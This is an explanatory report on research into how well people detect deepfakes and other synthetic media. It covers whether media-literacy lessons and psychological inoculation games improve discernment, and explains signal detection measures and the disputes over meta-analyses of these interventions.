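# Does media-literacy and inoculation training protect people against synthetic media?

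## Synthetic media and the kinds of protection on offer

Synthetic media are images, audio, video and text that artificial intelligence has generated or substantially altered. A deepfake is a piece of synthetic media made to pass as a genuine recording of a person or event. The word combines "deep learning", the family of techniques behind modern AI, with "fake". *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025), a review of research on how well people spot deepfakes, traces the word to a Reddit user named u/deepfakes, who shared such videos in 2017. The review uses the word more narrowly, for media that give one person the likeness of another. That definition fitted the early deepfakes, which mostly swapped a face in existing footage or matched a speaker's lips to new words. Current generators can also produce a whole scene from a typed description, animate a single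 photograph or clone a voice, so the wider definition is now more useful.

Schools, technology companies and psychologists offer protections against synthetic media. Some try to improve people's ability to judge what they see. Others attach information to the item so that viewers have less to work out for themselves.

### Made by AI, and false

Whether a picture misleads is a separate question from whether AI made it. A generated clip of a melting glacier shows ice that nobody filmed, but glaciers are melting. A real photograph of a flood deceives people when it is posted with the wrong town and year. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a review of current image generators and their use as false evidence, that staging, darkroom editing and misleading captions were a problem long before image generators. They also describe a mixed case that is harder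 to deal with. Some generators now search the web as they work, so they can put a correct street sign or company emblem into an invented incident, which makes it more believable.

A tool that reliably shows where a file came from may not show whether the event it depicts took place. Researchers who measure discernment, the ability to tell true or authentic items from false or synthetic ones, sometimes test whether people can judge truth and sometimes whether they can judge authenticity. A person who is good at noticing dubious news claims may not be good at noticing synthetic faces.

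### Three harms

In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, a social media account posted an AI-generated picture showing the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster badly damaged. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, halted trains until it could inspect the bridge, and 32 services ran late. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) cite this in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* as an example of a fake on social media influencing an operational decision.

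A fake can do harm without convincing anyone, although people would usually describe the Lancaster case as one of mistaken belief. A Network Rail controller who thought the picture was probably synthetic would still have had good reason to stop the trains, given the danger if it was real. Being better at spotting AI images would have helped only if it had made the controller nearly certain the picture was fake.

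A fake can also sway people's opinions, whether or not they question its authenticity. Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, tested this at Utah Valley University with 632 Americans. Participants said how they would vote on an invented ballot initiative about federal housing assistance, watched one of four videos (a real or an AI-generated speaker, for or against), and answered the question again. Opinions shifted about as much after the synthetic videos as after the real ones, and viewers rated the synthetic speakers as comparably trustworthy. Students made the fakes with publicly available tools and, according to a report by the Utah radio station KUER (Rikard-Bell, 2026, *Think you can spot a deepfake?*), an "old student-owned laptop".

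This is weaker evidence of persuasion than it sounds. Every participant watched a video, so there was no control group to show how much people's answers change when they are simply asked twice. The researchers also measured the size of each shift but ignored its direction. The experiment does support the claim that viewers responded to a synthetic speaker the same way as to a real one.

The third harm is that people doubt what is real, and the Utah study found some sign of it. After the second vote, the researchers told participants that the video might have been AI-generated and asked whether it was. Of those who had watched a deepfake, 16.4% identified it and 58.7% thought it was real. Across both kinds of video, 19.3% of participants answered "deepfake", so they must have given that answer slightly more often for genuine videos than for deepfakes. In the CBS News article *AI deepfakes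 pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn*, a cybersecurity expert who works on political campaigns said, "When you can't tell what's legitimate, you question everything." This doubt also helps anyone who wants to dismiss an embarrassing recording as a deepfake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

### How well people do without training

Somoray and colleagues reviewed 40 studies found in searches that ended in December 2023. When researchers showed people an item and asked directly whether it was fake, average accuracy ranged from 57.6% to 75.43%. Guessing gives 50% in a test with equal numbers of fake and genuine items. These figures are out of date because they measure how well people detected face swaps and lip-syncing from generators of several years ago, and generators have since improved.

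Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence of the change in *DF26*. They used seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 to build a collection of silent five-second clips of a single person speaking in public. They then had people judge these alongside two other collections, made up largely of swapped faces and animated talking heads, the older style of deepfake. People caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in the two other collections, but only 52.6% of the fakes from the new generators. Their accuracy on real clips stayed about the same.

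The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", overstates its results. People detected 52.6% of the fake clips, which would amount to guessing if they had also called about half of the real clips fake, but they recognised 76.0% of the real ones. Weighting the two rates equally gives an accuracy of about 64%, which is poor but better than chance.

Other recent tests with silent video found similar accuracy. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 American adults everyday scenes, half of them from the generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, and found 62.5% accuracy. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found 60% among 87 viewers with no professional background in AI or video. Those viewers spotted 79% of the clips that a generator had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description.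 There were just six clips of each sort, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Viewers answered "real" slightly more than half the time overall, which does not support the paper's claim of a general bias toward assuming that videos are synthetic. They did clearly show that suspicion with natural scenery, recognising real footage only about 48% of the time.

Results for still images are far less consistent. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found that 165 users averaged 54% accuracy. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found 85.2% among 1,664 people who judged portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, two leading generators of mid-2025. Much of the gap must come from the choice of pictures. Pavão deliberately chose difficult images, while many of Kim and Kim's participants said a painting-like look gave the synthetic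 portraits away. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants averaged 76% on AI-generated images, but their accuracy on individual images ranged from 32% to 99%. Accuracy also varied by viewer, falling by about 0.6 percentage points with each year of age among Kim and Kim's participants on phones.

Recent studies can use old fakes. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 2,203 students at the University of Florida rate still faces and 1,901 rate videos. Accuracy was 49% on the faces and 63% on the videos. The faces came from StyleGAN2 and the videos from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a collection published in 2020. Old fakes can still be hard to spot. StyleGAN2 did one narrow thing, the head-and-shoulders portrait, extremely well, and the researchers removed images with visible flaws. Students did worse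 on those faces than Kim and Kim's participants did on portraits from much newer and more versatile systems.

| Material | Test | Fakes caught | Genuine items recognised | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces from StyleGAN2 | Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 31% | 67% | 49% |
| Portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | Kim and Kim | 84.7% | 85.7% | 85% |
| Older deepfake videos | Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 50% | 75% | 63% |
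| Videos from Veo 3, LTX Video and Wan VACE | Sarfraz and colleagues | 57% | 64% | 60% |
| Videos from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney | Xue and colleagues | 61.5% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Public-speaking videos from seven generators | Shykula and colleagues | 52.6% | 76.0% | 64% |

Recognising a speaker and recognising that a voice is AI-generated are separate tasks. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports a 2025 study by Barrington and colleagues in which participants took a cloned voice for the real speaker about 80% of the time, and were right about whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time. But the 1,290 listeners in Tang's *VIPBench* (2026) judged a clone and a real recording of the same public figure to be two different people in 41% of responses.

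People seem to do worse with scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants listened to 16 excerpts from simulated calls and scored below chance, often accepting the synthetic voices and suspecting the human ones. Many relied on hesitations, pauses and shifts of tone, which speech generators now reproduce. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026), Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues describe synthetic faces and voices as perceptually indistinguishable from real ones for typical people. That fits the results for the scam calls and the StyleGAN2 faces, but hardly those for the portraits.

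Nearly all of these figures overstate how well people spot fakes in everyday life, because the participants knew that some items were fake and were looking for them, whereas someone scrolling through a feed usually is not. The Utah participants watched their video without any warning, which may partly explain why so few of them identified a deepfake afterwards. They could also answer "unsure", which most of the other tests did not allow. Those who called themselves "extremely familiar" with deepfakes judged their video correctly 40.5% of the time, about the same as those who were "not at all familiar" (41.9%).

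People are also poor judges of their own skill. In the test by Xue and colleagues, the weakest quarter of participants expected to get 59% right and got 45%. Participants who rated their own AI literacy highly did better than the rest but overrated themselves by more. This suggests that awareness and confidence are not enough without training.

### What is on offer

Media-literacy training teaches general habits for judging information, such as checking who published a claim or looking up what other sites say about the source. Inoculation, or prebunking, warns people about a form of manipulation and shows them a weakened, refuted example before they encounter real attempts. Perceptual training gives people practice in spotting visible or audible differences between AI-generated and genuine recordings, such as malformed hands or shadows that fall the wrong way.

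The remaining methods act on the item instead of the person. A label is a notice on an item saying that it is AI-generated, altered or disputed; on some platforms users write such notices themselves, as crowd-written notes. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file, stating what made the file and how somebody edited it. A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, which a matching detector can read. (Automated detectors can also work alongside human judges.)

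Perceptual training, provenance records and watermarks help show whether AI made an item. Media-literacy training and inoculation mainly help people judge whether to believe a claim, and labels can do either. A provenance record could have shown within seconds that the Lancaster picture was synthetic if the record had survived, but Wu and colleagues note that a screenshot or a platform's re-encoding of the file can strip it out. If the picture had been a genuine photograph of another broken bridge with "Lancaster" in the caption, a provenance record would not have helped, but the habit of checking a second source would have helped a great deal.

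Four questions decide how much any of these methods is worth.

Most trials test whether people judge media better immediately after a lesson or while a label is in view. They usually do this in a survey, with participants who are paying attention because a researcher asked them to. An immediate improvement is necessary for protection, but it doesn't show that a whole population is safer.

None of the experiments that Somoray and colleagues reviewed tested participants again later, so for a long time there was no evidence from deepfake research on whether the effects of training last.

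Does the training carry over to unfamiliar kinds of synthetic media? Someone who has practised on portraits will also encounter street scenes, video and telephone calls, made with generators that did not exist when they were trained.

Training may also affect trust in true information. A person can catch every deepfake by calling everything fake, so training that pushed people in that direction would score well on any test made up only of fakes.

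## How trials measure discernment, and how the measure can change the verdict

Trials that mix genuine items with fakes let researchers count both kinds of mistake. For each group of participants, the hit rate is the share of fakes that people call fake, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine items that people call fake. Training often raises both rates. Researchers then have to combine the two to tell whether the trained group judges better or just says "fake" more often, and the answer can depend on the formula they use.

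Discernment can be calculated using signal detection theory. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, traces the theory to Second World War studies of radar operators, who had to decide whether a blip on the screen was a plane or static. An operator who reported every blip would miss no planes but raise constant false alarms, while one who reported only the clearest blips would raise few false alarms but miss some planes. Both might be equally good at telling planes from static.

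### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose that every picture gives a viewer some impression of fakeness, from very weak to very strong. Genuine pictures vary, since some have strange lighting or an awkwardly placed hand, and fakes vary too. If we plot how often each strength of impression occurs, genuine pictures form a bell-shaped curve, and fakes form a second curve that overlaps the first but is shifted toward stronger impressions. The viewer settles on a cut-off and calls a picture "fake" if its impression is stronger than that.

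Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely values spread around their average). The criterion, written c, is the position of the viewer's cut-off relative to the point halfway between the centres. Nobody can observe either directly, but both follow from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

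d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve with that percentage of the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the average. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A person with a d′ of 0 cannot tell fakes from genuine items. With the cut-off halfway, a d′ of 1 gives 69% accuracy and a d′ of 2 gives 84%. A positive c means the person is reluctant to say "fake", and a negative c means they say it readily.

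Anyone comparing papers has to check how each one defines a hit and what a positive c means. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* defines a hit as a true item that a person judges true. In *Misinformation effects in an online sample*, a positive c means a leaning towards "false", the opposite of its meaning in this report.

Headlines usually report the share of fakes caught, which can rank two groups' discernment in the wrong order. In the silent-video tests described earlier, Xue and colleagues' participants caught more of the fakes than Shykula and colleagues' did (61.5% against 52.6%), but they also called more of the real clips fake (36.5% against 24%). Their d′ works out lower, at 0.64 against 0.77.

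Testing people only on fakes can also hide a real improvement. Kamali and colleagues tested intelligence analysts before and after a short training, using images that were half genuine and half synthetic. Overall accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, mainly because accuracy on the genuine images rose by 14.2 points, so a test with only fakes would have missed most of the benefit.

### A worked example

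*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared several short lessons on spotting AI-generated images with no lesson at all. The most effective lesson paired written tips with example images. The first two columns below come from the paper's results, and the other two apply the formulas to those results.

| Group | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
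|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 61.3% | 16.0% | 1.28 | 0.35 |
| Lesson with example images | 74.3% | 20.0% | 1.49 | 0.09 |

The untrained group called 16.0% of genuine images fake, so its cut-off was 0.99 standard deviations above the average genuine image. It called 61.3% of the fakes fake, so the same cut-off was 0.29 standard deviations below the average fake. The two averages are therefore 0.99 + 0.29, or 1.28, standard deviations apart. The cut-off was 0.35 above the midpoint of 0.64, so these people needed a fair amount of evidence before they would call an image fake.

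After the lesson, d′ was higher and c was lower, meaning that people separated genuine and fake images better and were also readier to say "fake". If the untrained group had lowered its cut-off until it doubted 20.0% of genuine images, with no gain in skill, it would have caught about 67% of the fakes. So of the 13-point rise in hits, roughly 6 points could have come from greater suspicion alone and 7 from better separation.

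### When fakes are rare

Each participant in this trial judged ten fakes and five genuine images. Outside a test, genuine images may be far more common than fakes, so a small rise in the false-alarm rate would affect many more images. At the trial's rates, if 50 of 1,000 images were fake, the trained group would catch about 6 more fakes than the untrained group (37 against 31) but doubt about 38 more genuine images (190 against 152). The trained group would make about 203 errors in total, against about 172 for the untrained group.

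The table below shows overall accuracy for the same two groups as the share of fakes changes.

| Share of fakes | No lesson | Lesson with example images |
|---|---|---|
| Two in three, as in the trial | 69% | 76% |
| One in two | 73% | 77% |
| One in twenty | 83% | 80% |

The lines cross at a prevalence of about 23%. Above that, the lesson reduces total errors, and below it the lesson increases them.

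Total errors are a crude way to judge a lesson, though, because they don't account for how much harm each kind of mistake does. With 50 fakes in 1,000 images, a person who called every image genuine would make only 50 errors, far fewer than either group, but would have no protection. At this prevalence, the lesson leads people to wrongly doubt about six more genuine images for each extra fake they catch. That trade-off is worthwhile for someone who can check a doubtful picture with a phone call, but not for someone who stops believing photographs.

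These calculations are also less exact than they look because they use group averages. If some members of a group are readier than others to say "fake", a d′ calculated from the group's average rates is usually lower than the average of the members' own d′ values. Calculating d′ for each person is also awkward when each person judges only five genuine images. Anyone who gets all five right has a false-alarm rate of 0%, for which z is infinite, so researchers have to adjust that rate before calculating d′.

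The rise in false alarms was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The 98% confidence interval for the change ran from a 1.3-point fall to a 9.2-point rise, or from 12 fewer doubted images to 88 more among the 950 genuine ones. Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but the result is inconclusive by their own test. They had decided in advance to count the effect as negligible only if the whole interval lay within 5 points of zero, and it did not.

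They then repeated the trial with a smaller sample, having registered their hypotheses and analysis beforehand. The lesson with example images raised hits from 68.5% to 81.1%, while false alarms barely changed, from 16.7% to 16.9%. Among 1,000 images, 50 of them fake, that would mean about 6 more fakes caught and only 2 more genuine images doubted. Total errors would fall whenever more than about 2% of images were fake. Hits rose by almost the same amount in both trials. When fakes are rare, whether the lesson reduces total errors depends on the change in false alarms, which neither trial was large enough to estimate precisely.

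In the repeat trial, the criterion c fell from 0.24 to 0.04, although people were hardly any more likely to doubt a genuine image. This happened because c measures how far the cut-off is from the halfway point between the curves. The lesson made fakes look more obviously fake, which moved their curve, and therefore the halfway point, further along the line while the cut-off stayed put. A fall in c is a sign of general suspicion only when false alarms rise with it.

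### Scores built from rating scales

Many trials, especially those that use news headlines, ask participants to rate each item on a scale, for example from 1 (unreliable) to 7 (reliable), rather than label it "real" or "fake". The researchers then subtract the average rating of the false items from that of the true items and treat a larger gap as better discernment.

Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, show that the gap between mean ratings can change when discernment does not. They start with Higham's move from Canada, where undergraduate essays averaged about 70%, to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark. Higham had to re-mark a first batch of essays to bring the average down to about 62%, but still had the same opinion of them.

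The true-minus-false gap in headline ratings can also change when people's ability to tell true from false does not. Higham and colleagues modelled three sets of imaginary raters, all with the same ability (a d′ of exactly 1). Those who spread their ratings across the scale had a gap of 0.997. Those who demanded more evidence before giving a high rating had a gap of 1.184, and those who gave mostly 1s and 7s had a gap of 2.180, more than twice the first.

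Their remedy is to ignore the numbers on the scale and treat each step as a possible cut-off. Each cut-off gives one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, and these pairs trace a curve. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discernment. Across the three imaginary groups, the area varied by only 0.019.

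The choice of score mattered for *Bad News*, an online game designed to inoculate players against fake news. An earlier analysis of average ratings had found that the game improved discernment. Higham and colleagues went back to the same data and found an area of 0.82 before the game and 0.83 after it, which is no real change, while players had become clearly more reluctant to rate anything as reliable. (Whether inoculation in general improves discernment is still in dispute, and a later analysis of 33 experiments found that it does.)

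Even a good measure of discernment is not enough on its own. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, imagine one study in which people accept 50% of true news and 20% of false news, and another in which they accept 80% and 50%. Both studies have a 30-point gap and a d′ of 0.84, but people in the first reject half of all true news, while people in the second believe half of all false news. To show this difference, a trial has to report the criterion or both error rates.

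### What goes into the test

The mix of true and false items affects the scoring, as the worked example showed, and it may also affect how participants judge the items. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* describes an experiment in which people read feeds of mostly true or mostly false headlines. They made more errors, and made them faster, on whichever type was rarer. In a test made up mostly of fakes, the genuine items are the rare ones, so people who adapt to the test will doubt genuine items more often than they would in an ordinary feed.

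An experiment that varied the mix more finely did not find this. In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust and Fuels Overconfidence*, Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024) showed 2,735 Americans sets of headlines that were between 17% and 83% false. People who saw more false headlines trusted the news less afterwards and became more overconfident, but they did not rate individual headlines as less accurate, and their discernment did not change. The title of the 2023 preprint had ended in "Fuels Skepticism in News Judgment", and the change matters because the study has since been cited for a claim about scepticism. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, cites it when suggesting that the scepticism seen after some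 trainings may be a by-product of tests with more false items than true ones. The published results support that suggestion for trust in the news, but not for judgements of particular headlines.

The suggestion is also weak because the trained and untrained groups in a randomised trial see the same mix, which alone should make both equally suspicious. The mix could widen the gap between them only if trained people reacted to it more strongly. That is plausible, since people who are better at spotting fakes should notice sooner that a test is full of them, but neither experiment on the mix was designed to test a training programme.

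The choice of items can matter as much as the mix. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested lay people on ten categories of image that might serve as legal evidence. They missed only 29.1% of synthetic receipts and lists, the lowest miss rate of any category, but they also rejected 51.3% of the real ones. A test made up only of fakes would therefore make people look better at judging receipts than they are. With pictures of damaged electronics, they missed 43.1% of the fakes but rejected only 31.2% of the real images. Their d′ was about 0.52 for receipts and 0.66 for electronics, so they were better at telling real from fake with electronics, even though they missed more of the fakes.

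In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people recognised about 80% of real images of both everyday life and unusual scenes. They caught 58% of the fakes in the everyday set but only 40% in the unusual one. Researchers who used only the everyday set would report a d′ nearly twice as high as those who used only the unusual set (about 1.05 against 0.56).

How well people seem to judge news depends a lot on how the false items were chosen. Pfänder and Altay pooled 67 articles, with 194,438 participants, and found that people told true news from false quite well and leaned slightly towards doubt. Nearly all of those studies took their false headlines from fact-checking websites. Three papers instead collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them, and had fact-checkers or the researchers judge them soon afterwards. In those three, discernment was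 lower and people leaned towards believing too much. One likely reason is that false headlines that attract fact-checkers are easier to doubt than the average false headline.

Pfänder and Altay found that people told true from false headlines about equally well whether or not the headlines suited their politics, but were much more sceptical of those that did not. A test with many items hostile to a participant's side will therefore make that participant look more sceptical. The same could easily happen with deepfakes of politicians, because viewers already have a side.

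The choice of test items can also make a training look more effective than it is. If all the fakes in a test have the flaws that the lesson described, people will improve on the test but may gain little elsewhere. Stafford raises this possibility about inoculation research, much of which comes from one extended group of researchers. If their experiments share items with clear but unrealistic signs of falsehood, pooling more of the experiments would not remove the problem.

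### Recognising a technique, and deciding what to share

Some trials test whether people can name the manipulative technique in an item, rather than whether they can tell if the item is true. In one experiment that Higham and colleagues criticise, some participants watched a video explaining a technique such as the false dichotomy, which presents two options as if they were the only ones. All participants then read a statement that used the technique and picked its name from a list, and those who had watched the video did better. But the test had no neutral statements, so it could not show whether the video also led people to see manipulation where there was none.

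Even a perfect score on such a test would not show that a reader can tell true news from false, because honest sources use these techniques too. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a doctor who died two weeks after a Covid vaccination. Every word was accurate, but the headline implied that the vaccine caused the death, for which there was no evidence at the time. A reader who called it misleading would score a hit on a test of manipulation but a false alarm on a test of true and false news. Conversely, a synthetic picture of a damaged bridge, posted without commentary, may contain no rhetorical technique to recognise.

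Trials also measure what people say they would do, most often whether they would share an item. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,015 people and found that they rated true headlines as much more accurate than false ones, but their willingness to share headlines did not match those ratings. Training that improves judgement may therefore do little to stop false items spreading.

Sharing intentions are also unstable. In Geissler and colleagues' first trial, people without a lesson said they would share 14.7% of the images they had identified as fake, compared with 6.3% for people who had seen the example images. In the repeat trial, the untrained group's figure was only 5.8%, and the lessons had no significant effect. The two untrained groups answered the same questions about the same images, yet the difference between them was as large as the lesson's apparent effect in the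 first trial.

People's reports of their own caution can be just as misleading. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* asked people which answer they favoured when they could not decide. In the group that had judged unusual scenes, 89% said "AI-generated". Yet those same people had just accepted about 60% of the fakes as real, and their c of 0.54 indicates a reluctance to say "fake".

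Very little of this research observes behaviour directly. According to van der Linden and colleagues, a large field study on YouTube tested whether inoculation videos helped people recognise manipulation, but no field study had measured whether such training changes what people share. The closest evidence they found was a reduction in liking and sharing on a simulated social network.

Pfänder and Altay suggest that the extra attention a test demands may make people both more sceptical and more discerning than they are when browsing on their own. They also suggest that people may protect themselves mainly by sticking to reputable sources, without examining each item. A test that shows an unattributed image and asks "real or fake?" cannot measure that habit, however carefully the researchers calculate d′.

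## Psychological inoculation, and the dispute over what it improves

The choice of score matters especially for psychological inoculation, because its developers and critics disagree about whether it improves discernment, the ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news. The developers say it does, while the critics say it mainly makes people doubt both kinds. The two sides have worked largely from the same experiments, most of which the developers ran.

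### From William McGuire to misinformation

The social psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s while studying resistance to persuasion. He reasoned that people easily lose a belief they have never had to defend, much as a body succumbs to a virus it has never encountered. The early experiments therefore used truisms, such as the advice to brush one's teeth after every meal. Participants who first read a weak attack on the truism, along with a refutation, held on to the belief better when a stronger attack followed.

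Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023) reviewed the later research in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*. They describe the treatment as combining a sense of threat, which makes people want to resist, with a refutation in advance, which gives them the means to do so.

McGuire believed that inoculation worked only on beliefs nobody had yet challenged, which would rule out most political subjects. Sander van der Linden, now a psychologist at Cambridge, read McGuire's papers at Yale while studying public views of climate change. According to an article published by 1619 Education, van der Linden thought inoculation could also help people who had already encountered the misinformation, and he tested the idea in an online study of climate beliefs with more than 2,000 participants.

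Applying inoculation to misinformation also changed its goal. McGuire wanted to protect a particular belief, so a participant who resisted every argument against it counted as a success. News readers must resist false claims and still accept true ones, and the original theory gave no reason to expect both.

### One treatment, step by step

Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019), in *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation*, tested their own game, *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes. The player acts as a producer of fake news who must win followers without losing all credibility.

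Players get the forewarning from the premise, learning at the outset that some people use a known set of techniques to mislead others on purpose.

The fake posts that players choose from a menu and publish are weakened examples because players won't believe a false story they have just picked. The game covers six techniques: impersonating people, stirring up emotion, driving groups apart, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling.

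The refutation is an explanation of why each technique misleads.

Players practise by using the techniques themselves. Two meters show their followers and credibility, and both change with each choice. Players earn a badge for each technique they master, and they lose if their credibility falls to zero. The game gives them practice in making fakes but not in telling fakes from genuine news.

*Go Viral!*, a five-minute game about Covid-19 from the same research group, works in nearly the same way. It covers three techniques: fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories.

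Both games inoculate against techniques. Inoculation can also target a single claim, such as the idea that scientists disagree about whether people are warming the climate. This requires someone to anticipate the claim, and it offers little help against other claims. Roozenbeek and van der Linden hoped that teaching techniques would work as a "broad-spectrum vaccine". Another kind of inoculation refutes errors of reasoning. In *Tune in to the prebunking network!*, Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) did this with videos about fallacies such as the straw man, in which a speaker attacks a distorted version of an opponent's argument.

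Either kind could in principle address synthetic media. A campaign that expected a forged recording of a candidate could warn voters about that recording or teach them how impersonators work. *Bad News* comes closest to deepfakes with its lesson on impersonation, but that lesson covers posing as someone else through a fake account, and the game's trials tested people on headlines and short posts. The trials therefore provide evidence about whether people can judge a claim, but very little about whether they can recognise a synthetic face or voice.

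Treatments can also be passive, where people read or watch a prepared refutation, or active, where they help produce it. Biddlestone and colleagues suggest that people may learn more deeply from games but must be willing to finish them, whereas a short video can be shown as an advertisement to people who did not seek out training.

### What the games did to belief in true news

Roozenbeek and van der Linden put a short survey inside *Bad News*, and about 14,000 players agreed to rate the same five items before and after playing. Ratings fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations for each of the three false items and by no more than 0.04 for the two true items.

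That survey had no control group. Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, therefore randomly assigned 198 people to play *Bad News* or Tetris. Ratings of false posts fell more among the *Bad News* players. The test contained 18 false posts and three true ones, but the published analysis left out the true ones.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), two psychologists at the University of Southampton, brought the true items back into the analysis. For *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, they looked for every study of a fake-news game that had collected ratings of both true and false items and whose raw data they could obtain. Five of 41 papers qualified, and van der Linden co-wrote all five.

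They calculated each player's area under the curve and an index of bias, which runs from −1 (accepts everything) to 1 (doubts everything). The table gives the averages for people who played one of the games. Where researchers tested players several times afterwards, the "after" figure is the average of those tests.

| Trial | Players | Area before | Area after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
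| *Bad News*, volunteers inside the game | 13,564 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, compared with Tetris | 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| *Bad News*, harder set of posts | 480 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| *Bad News*, easier set of posts | 480 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| *Bad News*, tests over 13 weeks | 58 | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
| *Bad News*, tests over 9 weeks | 54 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
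| *Go Viral!*, volunteers inside the game | 1,771 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| *Go Viral!*, compared with Tetris | 151 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

Bias rose in all eight rows, and the rise was small enough to be due to chance only with the easier set of posts. The area under the curve barely changed. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games make people more suspicious of news in general without making them better at judging it.

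They attribute the gain in the largest trial to its test items. The two true items were that President Trump wanted a wall on the Mexican border and that Britain would leave the European Union in 2019. Players rated these 6.10 out of 7 before playing, and no game was likely to shake their belief in such widely reported news. The false items were obscure inventions, such as a pay dispute delaying *Game of Thrones*, so players could more easily change their minds about them. In the Tetris trial, the true posts were obscure too, such as one about Super Bowl ratings hitting a ten-year low, and players lowered their ratings of both true and false posts.

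The argument is good, but the table does not quite show that the games did nothing for discernment. The area rose in seven rows and fell in none. In the four trials with a Tetris group, *Bad News* or *Go Viral!* players gained between 0.01 and 0.03 more than Tetris players did. Single trials of this size can't distinguish such a gain from zero. In the trial with 96 players, the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a loss of 0.11 standard deviations to a gain of 0.29, and an area calculated from only three true posts is a rough measure. The gain would be small even if it were real. A rise in the area from 0.75 to 0.77 corresponds to a gain of about 0.09 in d′, less than half the gain from Geissler and colleagues' best lesson on AI-generated images in their first trial.

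*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports four independent replications of the experiment by teams of undergraduates at the University of Victoria in Canada, with 353 participants in all. The teams used eight true tweets and 24 false ones. Each team found, as the developers had, that *Bad News* lowered belief in false tweets more than Tetris did. But belief in true tweets fell almost as much among *Bad News* players, by 0.51 standard deviations against 0.58 for false ones. In one team, the drop was larger for false tweets by a barely significant margin. Across all four, the area under the curve did not improve, and the data were about eight times likelier if the game had no effect on it than if it had one.

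Stafford also cites an independent study by Hoes and colleagues (2024) as evidence against inoculation, but that study tested other methods. The Victoria replications are better evidence, although nearly all their participants were psychology students under 26.

### Two larger analyses, two answers

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) answered the criticism with *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in a single statistical model that jointly estimates the effect in each experiment and overall. They found that both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news, and neither made people more suspicious overall.

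*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint, reached the opposite conclusion. It is a network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments through the control groups they share, and it uses each participant's own answers from 30 experiments with 30,530 people. Media-literacy training, inoculation and an exercise in writing letters to older people did not raise d′, and all three made people more likely to call an item false. Only paying people for correct answers improved their discernment without making them more suspicious.

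| | Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | Simchon and colleagues | The network meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Five papers on two games | 33 experiments on games and videos | 30 experiments on several treatments |
| Participants, with control groups | 17,387 | 37,025 | 30,530 |
| Method | Area under the curve, one trial at a time | One model for all the trials | d′ and c, from ratings cut into "true" and "false" |
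| Discernment | No gain when true and false items were comparable | Better | No gain |
| Suspicion | Higher | Unchanged | Higher |

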